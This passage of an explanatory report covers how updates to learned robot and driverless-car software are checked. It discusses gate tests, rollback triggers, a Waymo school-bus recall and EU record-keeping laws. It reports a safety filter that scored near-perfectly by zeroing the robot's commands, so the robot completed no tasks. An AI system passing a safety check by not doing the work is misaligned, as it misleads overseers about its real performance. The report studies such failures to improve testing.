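Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the gate's perfect score was almost certain in advance, because they had chosen enough noise to push the loss well above the gate's 10% limit. The measured losses ranged from 16% to 36%. The 22.5% rejection rate is more informative, but it averages 0% in two repetitions with 40% and 50% in the other two. Not all of those rejections were mistakes, because ordinary retraining can also make a skill worse.

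The rollback method's three misses all came from one repetition, in which reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, too little to reach the 15% trigger. In a follow-up with different amounts of noise, the trigger caught 11 of 12 heavily damaged versions, 5 of 12 moderately damaged ones and no lightly damaged ones, for which average drops in reward reached 12.7%. A developer who sets the trigger at 15% therefore accepts any smaller loss.

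Qin and colleagues conclude that the gate should come first, with rollback as a backup. The 60 extra runs would take the fetching robot two hours, which is worth the time if a bad version could hurt someone. If a bad version could only slow the robot down, a developer might reasonably skip the gate and rely on rollback. Both methods would be unlikely to catch the rare violation in the fleet example. At a violation rate of 0.1%, there is a 3% chance of seeing at least one violation in a test of 30 runs, and a single violation would barely change the average reward.

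A safety test in the same study gave a misleading result because it counted violations and blocked actions but not completed tasks. A program that screened the robot's actions removed between 98% and 100% of violations on five single-arm tasks, mostly by replacing the robot's commands with zeros. The developers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and the program added an 8 cm margin on every side. With the program on, the robot completed none of the six tasks in the study, but it got an excellent score because it hardly moved. Qin and colleagues recommend checking that a safety program allows a run known to be good before testing it with dangerous commands.

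### A faulty update on public roads

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and with the new predictions it sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as being in the way and moved it on. Separate tests of the feature and the predictions could easily have missed this fault, because it arose from their combination.

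Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known event, which the company's field monitoring identified, happened on 22 September. In October, engineers analysing a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first event, and finished on 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Its chronology mentions no rollback to the earlier software version.

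Monitoring found the fault, but the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles over those eight weeks, before the fix was complete. That total is based on NHTSA's estimate of about two million miles a week, reported in The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn't stop for school bus* (2025).

The fault was also rare enough for an ordinary test to miss. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, so if "thousands" means 3,000, there was one citation for every 1,750 encounters. If violations occurred at that rate, a test with 300 typical encounters would show none 84% of the time. The true rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

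A shadow run would have been a good way to catch this fault. Both versions would have received the same images of the same stopped bus, so if only one had proposed driving on, the disagreement would have been easy to place at a particular moment. At the rate above, 3,000 encounters a week would have produced one or two such disagreements, which somebody would still have had to find among the harmless ones.

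People outside Waymo were also watching its cars. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). An email from the agency to Waymo cites 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by late November (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). At least some of the district's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. These cameras are an unusually independent check because they share no sensors or software with the car.

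Violations continued after the fix, and at least one had a different immediate cause. Preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure, because the failure also depended on a person's answer.

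NHTSA (2026) found that most of the incidents in its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix, and opened a further inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The period after the fix is much longer than the two months before it, so the larger number of incidents doesn't mean that the cars got worse. A fair comparison would use violations per thousand school-bus encounters, which requires a record of the encounters where nothing went wrong.

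### Legal duties to keep records

Waymo filed its report under US recall rules, even though it owned all the affected cars and had already updated them. Two European Union laws set out record-keeping duties for robots, but as of December 2026, neither set of duties applies to a typical industrial robot yet.

The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It introduces logging rules that have no equivalent in the directive. A machine must log the versions of safety software installed after it goes on the market and keep each record for five years from installation. If software performs a safety function in a machine that operates with some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves through learning, the machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

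The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has broader requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component of machinery that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Such a system must log events automatically throughout its life, and its provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must also have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale, and must report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The adopted text applies these requirements to AI in machinery from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

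These laws require records and monitoring, but they leave developers to decide how long a test result remains good evidence. Richard and colleagues suggest defining in advance when evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For a robot, the evidence might expire when it gets a new control policy or gripper, or moves to a different site. With a log of software versions, developers can then connect a change in behaviour with a particular update. Waymo used its records of each car's software to work out which vehicles the recall had to cover.
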